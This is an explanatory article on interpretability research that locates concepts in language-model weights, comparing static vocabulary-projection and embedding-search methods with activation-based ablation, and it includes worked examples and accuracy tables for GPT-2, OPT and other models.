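# Locating concepts in language model weights: static weight-based methods and activation-based methods compared

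## What does it mean to say where a model stores a concept?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. As a side effect, the model can complete sentences about chief executives, capital cities or Harry Potter without looking anything up. Nobody assigns those facts a place, but they must be stored somewhere in the weights, and some interpretability research (the study of how neural networks work inside) tries to find out where. The reasons are partly practical. *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses: correcting outdated information, removing stereotypes and offensive terms, and designing architectures that store knowledge better.

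Researchers look for stored concepts in two ways. Static, or weight-based, methods examine the weights without running the model, usually by comparing them with the vectors that represent words. Activation-based methods run the model on text and measure or alter the values it computes internally. Both rely on the same account of how a model turns a prompt into an answer.

### One prompt through a transformer

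Almost every large language model is a transformer, a stack of layers of identical design. Before the first layer, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model). If each word is one token, the prompt "The CEO of Apple is" has five tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. Each vector is a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one.

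Those five vectors are the starting points of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Information written early stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by writing the opposite.

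Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Attention consists of several heads, each of which copies a transformed version of information from earlier tokens to the current position. In the example, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", where the stream starts as only the embedding of "is", so anything the model uses there about Apple or CEOs has to arrive through attention. The MLP works on each position separately and adds its output to the stream at that position.

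After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "is" by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If the model has the fact, the first token of the right name gets the highest probability. In many models, including GPT-2, the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix.

Every component only adds to the stream, so the final scores can be written as a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for each attention head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. Like most work in this area, the derivation leaves out the normalisation steps between layers. Because the scores split this way, it makes sense to ask which component contributed to an answer. However, the sum counts only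 direct contributions. An MLP in layer 5 may add almost nothing to the score of the right name and still be indispensable, because a component in layer 20 depends on its output.

### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, and most searches for stored knowledge begin there. An MLP layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Its hidden units are its neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and each neuron has two vectors of its own. The key vector **k** (its input weights) determines when the neuron fires, and the value vector **v** (its output weights) is what the neuron then writes. For an input **x** from the residual stream, leaving out bias terms, the layer's output is

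MLP(**x**) = a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + … + aₙ**v**ₙ, where aᵢ = f(**x** · **k**ᵢ)

The dot product **x** · **k**ᵢ is large when the input points in the same direction as the key. The function f converts this dot product into the neuron's activation aᵢ. In older models, f is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then adds its value vector, multiplied by aᵢ, to the stream.

This algebra holds for any such network, trained or not. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text and the matching value holds information about what tends to come next. They tested the claim about keys on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys from each layer, found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each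 key most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as sentence beginnings that all end in "substitutes". From layer 10 on they were more often about meaning; one key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

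This is good evidence that keys are not arbitrary, but it comes from 160 of 65,536 keys in a small model, with one annotator per key. It also covers only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Inputs that activate it weakly may not share as clear a pattern.

The same experiments also suggest that "the neuron that stores the fact" is a simplification. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the layer's output was a sum of hundreds of value vectors. In at least 68% of cases, the token this output favoured most was not the top token of any single value vector in the sum, so the prediction came from the combination of vectors.

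Current models mostly use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two key vectors, a gate vector and an input vector. The model takes the dot product of the stream with each, passes one of the two results through the nonlinear function, and multiplies it by the other to get the activation. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the key-value reading to gated models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The MLP's output is still the sum of each neuron's activation times its value vector, so the second half of the formula is unchanged. It is harder to tell what makes a neuron fire, because that now depends on two vectors.

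### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to, or promote, several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent amounts of red, green and blue. There are too few neurons for each colour to have its own, but each can have its own direction in the plane: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly like the corners of a triangle. Different mixtures can then land on the same point. For example, a dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) both land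 on (1/3, 0). If at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each point identifies a single mixture. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Most concepts are sparse in this sense. Few passages of text, for example, concern both Harry Potter and stock tickers.

Small networks, at least, do find such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when they were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The paper says it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. Superposition is also distinct from polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural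 Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some of the polysemantic neurons seen in practice, and the toy models produced neurons with a single meaning as well as polysemantic ones.

Because of superposition, a concept may lie along a direction that no single neuron matches. A neuron that does carry the concept may also carry other information, so deleting the neuron will damage that too.

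### Weights and activations

In the formula above, the keys and values are weights, so training fixes them and they are the same for every prompt. The input **x** and the activations aᵢ vary with the prompt and with each token in it. If the prompt changes from "The CEO of Apple is" to "The capital of France is", the value vectors stay the same, and only the amount of each that the layer adds to the stream changes.

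Static methods examine only the weights, which stay the same for every input. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, give the main argument for this approach, which is that running a model over many inputs takes a lot of compute, and findings from one set of inputs may not hold for others. A search through the weights covers every neuron, including those that no test prompt activates, but it cannot show whether any input ever activates them. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues concede that a static method works with strictly less information, since a researcher who runs the model has the weights as well. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) adds that knowing where knowledge is stored is only a starting point, because it does not explain how a query reaches that knowledge during an ordinary run.

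Finding a concept in a model's activations is, by itself, weak evidence that the weights contain knowledge about it. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations of MLP neurons. The classifiers reached an average accuracy of 0.83 on a middle layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model and 0.80 on an untrained transformer with random weights, where the information came from the text itself.

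### Concepts, relations and facts

Studies of "where knowledge is stored" look for units of different sizes. The smallest is a single fact, which researchers write as a triple of subject, relation and object. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts, gives the example of Rome, "is located in" and Italy. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) pairs each subject and relation with a prompt that the object should complete, such as "The president of the United States is".

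A relation is the middle term of a fact, such as "CEO of", which is shared by thousands of facts, one for each company. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues search for this relation by using the embedding of the token "CEO" to represent it, and they test the result on 500 pairs of companies and chief executives. They state explicitly that they assume one token can represent the whole relation.

A concept can be a subject with many facts attached, such as Harry Potter (the author, the school, the friends, the plots of seven books). It can also be as diffuse as toxic language, which the same study represents by averaging the embeddings of 24 offensive tokens.

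A result at one of these levels does not necessarily hold at another. Deleting the weights a model uses for the CEO relation should damage its answers for all 500 companies, but would not show where the model stores the link between Apple and its CEO. Someone editing that link wants to change only the answer for Apple and leave the other 499 intact.

### Three things "stored here" can mean

The claim that a model stores Harry Potter in a certain value vector might mean that the concept can be read directly from the weights. The evidence would be that the vector is close to the embeddings of relevant words, or that multiplying it by the unembedding matrix (vocabulary projection) yields those words. Static methods can establish this on their own because the claim is only about the weights.

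The claim might instead be that the model uses these weights when Harry Potter comes up. Testing that requires running the model and intervening on it, because reading the weights can't show whether the model uses them. One test is to remove the weights and see which answers get worse. Another is causal tracing, which restores one internal value in a corrupted run and measures how far the right answer recovers. Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding under which activations represent something only if the system uses the information they carry to perform its task. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information an observer could decode from a brain area plays no part in producing behaviour if that area never passes it on.

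The claim might instead be that changing these weights changes the knowledge. To test this, researchers change the weights and then check the model's answers. *KnowledgeDebugger* lists the requirements for a good edit. The edit should change only the targeted fact, which is how the paper defines specificity, and it should alter few parameters. The model should still produce the new fact when the prompt is rephrased, and its overall quality should not drop.

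One of these claims can be true when another is false. A value vector may decode to a list of wizards while its key matches nothing that users type. A neuron may be essential to the answer even if the words it decodes to look like noise. The place where a model uses a fact also need not be the best place to alter it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, therefore traces where facts matter and separately measures where edits work best. In that study, both searches led to the same region.

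### Ablation, random baselines and control tasks

The most common way to test whether a model uses a component is ablation, which means zeroing, damaging or removing the component to see what the model loses. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues zero the key vectors closest to the embedding of "CEO", so the affected neurons no longer respond to the input, and then ask the model who runs each company. In OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, zeroing 2% of the keys reduced accuracy to 7%.

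That figure means little without two comparisons. The first is a random baseline, which tests whether removing any 2% of the keys would do similar damage. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen keys left accuracy on the CEO questions at 87%. The second is a control task, which uses unrelated questions to test whether the chosen keys matter for every kind of question. With those keys zeroed, the model still scored 100% on national capitals.

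These results are strong evidence that the search found keys the model needs for naming chief executives. It is less certain how specific the damage was, because that depends on the choice of control. When the same researchers widened the control from capitals to a group that also included stock tickers, film directors and novelists, average accuracy on the group fell by 30 to 40% across their smaller models. Accuracy on tickers alone fell by about 50%. Some of this drop is expected, since companies appear in both the ticker and the CEO questions, but it still suggests that capitals are a lenient control. The random baseline also has a weakness, because the keys nearest to "CEO" cluster in certain layers while a random draw spreads over all of them. Part of the gap between 7% and 87% could therefore reflect which layers were damaged. The researchers also suspect that zeroing many weights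 disturbs the general statistics of a layer, which would hurt every task a little, whatever those weights had stored.

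## Why can a weight vector be read as a list of words?

A value vector is a row of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which concept, if any, it represents. Vocabulary projection multiplies the value vector by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with the final residual stream, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This makes sense only if a value vector from the middle of the model resembles the vectors that the model normally decodes. Researchers first tried this kind of decoding on the residual stream.

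### The logit lens

A model's logits are the scores it gives to tokens just before the softmax. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) computed logits from the stream after intermediate layers of a 48-layer GPT-2 by applying the unembedding matrix to it. The post calls this method the logit lens. Very early layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and later ones gave guesses close to the final answer, often long before the last layer. At the end of the fragment "an aut", for example, intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor" and later layers favoured the correct "oregressive".

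The architecture does not guarantee that a weight vector can be read this way. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate the residual stream at every layer, so that the unembedding matrix would turn the stream into gibberish even though it held the same information. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why real models might not do this. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so a vector stays as it is unless the model learns to change it. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both make it likely, but not certain, that neighbouring layers use the same coordinates.

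### From the stream to a single value vector

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took the step from the stream to the weights. Let **e**(w) be the vector that the unembedding matrix holds for token w. Before an MLP layer, the logit lens gives w the score **x** · **e**(w). The layer then adds a₁**v**₁ + … + aₙ**v**ₙ to the stream, so the score becomes

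**x** · **e**(w) + a₁(**v**₁ · **e**(w)) + … + aₙ(**v**ₙ · **e**(w))

Each neuron's term in this sum is its activation aᵢ, which depends on the prompt but not on the vocabulary token w, multiplied by the dot product **v**ᵢ · **e**(w), which for a given neuron depends only on w. Geva and colleagues call this dot product a static score. The vocabulary projection of a value vector is the set of its static scores for all tokens in the vocabulary. A positive activation scales all these scores by the same factor, so the order of the tokens stays the same.

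The softmax exponentiates each token's score, then rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. Adding a number to a token's score therefore multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by e to the power of that number. With an activation of 0.5 and a static score of 2.2, the number added is 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, so the multiplier is e to the power 1.1, or about 3.

### Dot product and cosine similarity

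Suppose the stream has only three dimensions, the vocabulary has four tokens, and a neuron has the value vector (2, 1, 0).

| Token | Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1.5, −0.5, 2) | 2.55 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| wizard | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| wand | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| bank | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For "wizard", the dot product is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. For "the", it is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which puts "the" at the top of the list. The embedding of "the" points mostly in a different direction from the weight vector, but it scores highest because it is two and a half times as long as the others. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions. It ranks "wizard" first and "the" far behind.

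The lengths of the token embeddings affect the ranking by dot product, but the length of the value vector does not, since it multiplies every entry in a column equally. The dot product is the better measure of what the neuron does because the model itself computes dot products, so "the" does gain the most when this neuron fires. The cosine is more useful for learning what the neuron is about.

Embedding lengths also vary systematically in real models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) shows this in OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, after 10,000 training steps. In the output matrix, embedding length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for the most common tokens. Ranking by dot product will therefore favour tokens in some frequency ranges, whatever the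 neuron encodes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) excludes known glitch tokens, which are barely trained, from its search for readable directions because their extreme embedding lengths would otherwise skew the search.

### Reading key vectors

The argument so far covers only value vectors. The model takes the dot product of a key vector with the stream and keeps only the resulting number. It never adds the key itself to the stream, so there is no obvious reason to decode a key as if it were an output.

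Dar and colleagues supply one with a short piece of algebra. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, and let E′ be a right inverse of E, meaning a matrix for which EE′ is the identity matrix I. Such a matrix exists as long as the vocabulary is larger than the stream and the embeddings span all of its dimensions. Multiplying by the identity changes nothing, so one can insert EE′ into the dot product between stream and key:

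**x**ᵀ**k** = **x**ᵀ(EE′)**k** = (**x**ᵀE)(E′**k**)

The first bracket is the logit-lens reading of the stream, and both brackets contain one number for each token. The neuron's input is therefore a sum over the vocabulary, in which each token contributes its score in the stream times its entry in E′**k**. If the stream's scores are meaningful, the entries in E′**k** ought to be meaningful too, because they determine which tokens in the stream make the neuron fire.

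Many matrices satisfy EE′ = I, and the textbook choice is the pseudo-inverse. Dar and colleagues use the transpose Eᵀ, although it is not an exact inverse. In the toy vocabulary without "the", the transpose gives each token its dot product with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0): 0.96 for "wizard", 0.6 for "wand" and 0 for "bank". The inverse gives the amounts of each embedding that add up to the key: 1.33 of "wizard", −0.47 of "wand" and none of "bank". Both describe the key correctly, but the neuron responds positively to "wand", and only the transpose gives that word a positive number.

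The practical objection to the pseudo-inverse is that it keeps too little information in the top few dozen scores, which are all that people read out of 50,000. To test this, Dar and colleagues drew 300 random vectors and projected both members of each pair into the vocabulary, one with the embeddings and the other with the candidate inverse. They kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection and checked how well the product of the two shortened lists reproduced the pair's true dot product. The agreement averaged 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose was also better for value vectors at list lengths up to 500, while the two were about equal for streams. With much longer lists, the pseudo-inverse was better. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse scored higher at most lengths but behaved erratically, so the researchers still preferred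 the more predictable transpose. The transpose is a compromise for human readers, and it would be exact only if the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, which they aren't in real models.

The same calculation has a simpler justification. If a key is a detector, we can find what it detects by measuring its response to each token embedding. Multiplying the key by Eᵀ does this for the whole vocabulary at once.

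### How often people find a concept in the list

Geva and colleagues sampled 280 value vectors, ten from each layer of the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the 2020 study of keys and the 12-layer GPT-2. They asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in each vector's top 30 tokens. A pattern counted if at least four tokens shared it. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. Another had "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

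People are good at finding patterns in noise, so the students also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, they assigned 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept for real vectors and 22.7% for random ones. In GPT-2, the figures were about 37% and 16%. The contrast is sharper for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of GPT-2's top tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones. The students found no patterns of meaning or grammar in the Wikipedia model's random vectors, so the patterns they did find there must have been names, which fill much of its vocabulary.

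These figures are shares of tokens, not of neurons, and in GPT-2 nearly two thirds of the top tokens fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the figures are too low because the task took 8.5 minutes per vector and involved rare words, word fragments and patterns that require specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but the baseline used only ten random vectors, and annotators who miss real patterns might also miss spurious ones.

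The complete output of an MLP layer was harder to read than the single value vectors that make it up. Excluding patterns of stopwords and punctuation, the students assigned 11.8% of the top tokens of GPT-2's complete MLP outputs to a concept, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. Because the residual stream receives only the complete output, a readable value vector may be part of an update that isn't readable.

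An intervention gives more direct evidence that the lists predict behaviour. The researchers spent less than five minutes picking ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words such as "safe", "thanks" and "peaceful". They then fixed the activations of the corresponding neurons at 3, a high value, while GPT-2 completed 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, whereas blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. Fluency declined, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Using ten vectors chosen only because an automatic toxicity filter had rated them harmless lowered the toxic share only to 52.7%. The content of the lists therefore made a difference, though the comparison is small, with ten vectors in each group.

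The top of the list deserves more attention than the bottom because, in the same study, tokens mostly lost first place when neurons raised other tokens' scores, not when neurons lowered theirs. The study examined the ten neurons in each layer that contributed most to the update. When an MLP layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 moved a token into first place permanently, the largest contribution from any of those neurons averaged 8.5. When a token lost first place, the average contribution to its score was 0.1. The last few layers were an exception, with strong negative contributions to the leading token.

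### Fine-tuned weights, twin models and stitched classifiers

Dar and colleagues looked for evidence beyond people's impressions of single lists. For GPT-2 medium, they compared the top 100 tokens of each neuron's key with those of its value. The overlap was well above that of random pairings, as expected if a neuron reads and writes related things, but it was still small. Only about 5% of pairs overlapped by at least 15%. They also averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked value vectors by their dot product with the average, which turned up vectors about measurement. Projection can therefore also be used to search for vectors, starting from words.

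The team also projected changes in weights into the vocabulary. They trained the top three layers of the small GPT-2 further, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. The projected differences often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", so one could tell from the weights alone what the extra training had been about. However, this evidence comes from randomly chosen examples, without a count of how often the method works.

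The words also appeared only in weights that read from the stream, including the keys. They did not appear in the value vectors, where projection is better justified. This may be because the retrained model ended in a two-way classifier and no longer predicted words, so its new outputs did not have to point towards words.

If the vocabulary works as a common coordinate system, it should also let us compare models. BERT is an older Google model that fills in missing words, and researchers have trained 25 copies of it from different random starting points. The copies' raw weights are not comparable, since dimension 17 in one copy has nothing to do with dimension 17 in another. Dar and colleagues projected the weights of two copies into the shared vocabulary, measured the correlation between every pair of vectors, and used the results to match each layer of one copy to a layer of the other.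 Layers tended to match those at the same depth, whereas the matching looked random without the projection. This success is more surprising because BERT's output stage contains a nonlinear step that the theory leaves out. But the comparison averages thousands of correlations per pair of layers, so it could succeed because of broad tendencies in each layer, such as favouring common or rare tokens, even if few single vectors encode a recognisable concept.

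The most ambitious test joined two models. The researchers ran film reviews through GPT-2 medium, took the stream from one of its layers, and converted it to vocabulary scores. They then converted those scores into the coordinates of the small GPT-2 with the pseudo-inverse of its embeddings, which was appropriate because nobody had to read the scores. The three retrained layers of the small model then classified the review, with no training after the join. In 3 of 11 attempts, accuracy reached roughly 70% when the stream came from the upper layers, against 50% for guessing. The other eight did not do significantly better than chance. Some information about sentiment can evidently pass through the vocabulary, but overall tone is a crude property, and the transfer was unreliable.

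### Layer normalisation and biases

The derivations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each part of a layer and before the final unembedding. Dar and colleagues argue that it can be ignored because it changes the size of an update but not its direction. This is only approximately true, because standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, and both steps can change the direction.

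Geva and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation by comparing the top 30 tokens for every value vector in GPT-2 with and without it. On average, 64.5% of the tokens that appeared in either list appeared in both, or 23 to 24 shared tokens out of 30. For random vectors, the overlap was about 0%. A concept that shows up in ten tokens will generally still be recognisable after normalisation, but the exact ranking may change. However, the test normalised each value vector alone, while the model normalises the whole stream, so the amount of rescaling in a real run depends on everything else in the stream.

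Biases are constants that some models add to a neuron's input or a layer's output. An output bias raises the same tokens on every prompt, but it doesn't belong to any one neuron, so it doesn't appear in any neuron's list. An input bias shifts the neuron's threshold for firing, so a neuron whose key projects perfectly to words about coffee could still almost never fire if its bias is very negative.

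### Tied and untied embeddings

Some models, such as GPT-2, have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for input and output, so there is only one matrix to use for the projection. Many newer models have separate input and output matrices. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models with tied embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those without. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties the matrices in models with up to 4 billion parameters but not in those with 8 billion or more.

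When the input and output matrices are separate, they have little in common. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found an average cosine of 0.012, as expected for unrelated directions. The average rose only to 0.574 after they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other. Projecting a value vector with the input matrix of such a model would therefore give an almost arbitrary list of words.

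Value vectors can be read with the unembedding matrix whether or not the model ties it to the input embeddings, because the derivation uses the unembedding matrix in either case. The choice of matrix is harder for keys. The detector argument requires input embeddings, while the algebraic argument works with whichever matrix makes the stream readable, and that may change with depth. The stream consists largely of input embeddings in early layers, but by the last layers it has to be in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Avrahamy and colleagues chose their layers accordingly. In Gemma 2, which ties its embeddings, they studied an early layer and a middle one, but in Llama 3.1, which does not, they studied only two middle-to-late layers.

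Tying also pushes the shared matrix toward its output role. In a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the matrix's learning signal early in training came from that role. Lopardo and colleagues found that the trained matrix resembled the untied version's output matrix (similarity of 0.719 after fitting) more than its input matrix (0.525). A tied model's embeddings therefore mainly reflect how the model predicts a token, and only secondarily how it reads one as input.

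### Gated neurons can subtract their value vector

The original key-value account covered ReLU networks, where activations are never negative, so a neuron can only promote the tokens at the top of its list. GPT-2's activation function allows slightly negative values, and Geva and colleagues found that some negative activations were among the ten largest contributions to a layer's update. In gated MLPs, negative activations can be as strong as positive ones.

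*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that the gate mostly determines whether a neuron acts at all, because the nonlinear function applied to the gate vector's dot product makes strongly negative values close to zero. The input vector's dot product does not pass through this function and can have either sign. If the gate contributes 1 and the input vector's dot product is −3, the neuron with value vector (2, 1, 0) adds (−6, −3, 0) to the stream and lowers the score of "wizard" by 6.6.

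The sign of a value vector is therefore arbitrary in these models. Reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's input vector and its value vector leaves its behaviour the same but reverses the order of its token list. Anyone reading the list has to look at both ends, and cannot tell from the list alone which end the neuron promotes and which it suppresses.

The cosine between a neuron's input vector and its value vector does not change when both signs flip. A neuron with a strongly positive cosine tends to reinforce a direction it detects, while one with a strongly negative cosine tends to remove it. Gerstner and Schütze computed this cosine for every layer of 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. In all of them, the median was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. So a late-layer neuron whose value vector resembles "wizard" may remove that concept.

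### Early layers

The assumption most likely to fail is that a vector in the middle of the model uses the same coordinates as the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model in the style of GPT-3, and was also unreliable on BLOOM, a large multilingual model. GPT-Neo-2.7B has tied embeddings, so using the same matrix for input and output embeddings does not make the layers between them readable.

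Apart from normalisation, the projection of a value vector from layer 3 gives its direct effect on the final scores. But an early neuron may affect the output mainly through later layers, which can respond to directions that match no token. The projection may therefore capture only a minor part of the neuron's effect.

The tuned lens corrects the logit lens by fitting a separate conversion for each layer, adjusted until the decoded scores resemble the model's final prediction. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces another correction, the Jacobian lens. This method measures how small changes to the residual stream at one layer alter the stream at the end, averages the result over a thousand prompts, and applies the resulting matrix before the unembedding. It recovers meaningful words in layers where the logit lens gives none, although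 readings from roughly the first third of the model remain noisy. Both methods need to run the model on text, so a researcher who uses them to read a weight vector gets a better translation but again depends on a sample of inputs.

For weights, the problem is more serious in some models than in others. The students in the 2022 study found concepts at every depth of both their models. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, which refines vocabulary projection, scored above a random baseline in early, middle and late layers. The gains were largest in the middle and late layers, where projections also become more sharply peaked during training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, classes vocabulary projection as correlational rather than causal evidence. It recommends such methods, which need little compute, for generating hypotheses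 and screening candidates.

### What the top tokens leave out

Thirty tokens are less than a thousandth of GPT-2's vocabulary. Two value vectors can have the same top thirty tokens and differ everywhere else in the list, including at the bottom, which contains the tokens the neuron suppresses when its activation is positive. The list also doesn't show when the neuron fires or how strongly.

Some vectors have a function that their tokens do not reveal. Geva and colleagues grouped value vectors by similarity and found that a small fraction, 1.7% in GPT-2 and 1.1% in the Wikipedia model, accounted for the most extreme updates. Some of these vectors were in the upper layers and promoted rare, unlikely tokens. Reading their token lists as concepts would suggest a neuron devoted to obscure words. Since the model's prediction was often already settled by the upper layers, the researchers suggest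 that these vectors pass it along without changing its leading tokens.

The vocabulary is a further limit because each entry is a single token, and many concepts have no such token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* names this as a shortcoming of its lens, and it applies equally to the simpler projection. Harry Potter, for example, has no row in an ordinary unembedding matrix, so a vector that encodes him can at best show up as "Harry", "Potter", "wizard" and fragments of other names, from which a person has to infer the rest. A vector that encodes a property with no characteristic words, such as the current token's position in its sentence, may produce a list that looks like noise.

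## Can a concept be found by searching the weights with its embedding?

To find where a model stores knowledge about chief executives, a researcher can take the embedding of "CEO" and search for weight vectors that resemble it. This avoids labelling the token list of every value vector. OPT-6.7B has 524,288 value vectors, and labelling them all at the speed of Geva and colleagues' annotators would take one person about 37 years of full-time work. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues built a search method on this idea and tested it on eight models, from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Bloom (176 billion).

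### How the search works

1. Form the query **e**. This is the embedding of one token, such as "CEO", or the average of several tokens' embeddings.
2. Choose one type of weight vector, such as keys, and compute the cosine similarity (**e** · **p**) / (|**e**| |**p**|) between the query and every vector **p** of that type, in all layers.
3. Rank the vectors from all layers together and keep the k most similar.

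None of these steps requires running the model, and the search takes little compute. Searching the keys of OPT-6.7B takes about two billion multiplications, the same number the model performs with those weights for each token it processes. To test whether the search has found anything, the researchers zero the k vectors and compare the damage with a random baseline and a control task.

The method doesn't project weights into the vocabulary, so it doesn't require choosing an inverse for the embedding matrix. However, a cosine search is equivalent to using the transpose, except that it also divides by the vectors' lengths.

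Zeroing a neuron's key makes its activation constant, and usually zero, while zeroing its value vector removes its output. Either way the neuron stops contributing, so a key search and a value search differ mainly in which neurons they select. Dar and colleagues found little overlap between the top tokens of a neuron's key and those of its value, so the two searches should mostly select different neurons.

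The search always returns k vectors, even if none of them is a good match. OPT-6.7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space of that size the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Even if all the keys were random, 2% of them would have a cosine above 0.03 with "CEO". Being in the top 2% therefore doesn't show that a vector has much to do with chief executives, so the evidence for the method has to come from the ablations.

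### Results for "CEO"

The companies in the CEO questions come from the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The researchers chose national capitals as the control because even small models tend to answer those questions correctly. Accuracy evidently counts only the questions that the intact model gets right, although the paper doesn't say so. GPT-2 medium scores 98% on the CEO questions with a random 0.1% of its keys removed. If all 500 companies counted, that would be 490 correct answers, more than such a small model could plausibly give.

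The table gives accuracy after zeroing keys. The number of keys follows from each model's layer count and width.

| Model | Keys in 2% | CEOs, nearest 0.1% zeroed | CEOs, nearest 2% zeroed | CEOs, random 2% zeroed | Capitals, nearest 2% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1,966 | 77% | 41% | 83% | 88% |
| OPT-1.3B | 3,932 | 78% | 19% | 87% | 98% |
| OPT-6.7B | 10,486 | 69% | 7% | 87% | 100% |
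| GPT-NeoX-20B | 21,627 | 35% | 14% | 76% | 71% |
| OPT-66B | 47,186 | 75% | 24% | 90% | 82% |
| Bloom-176B | 80,282 | 46% | 15% | 87% | 99% |

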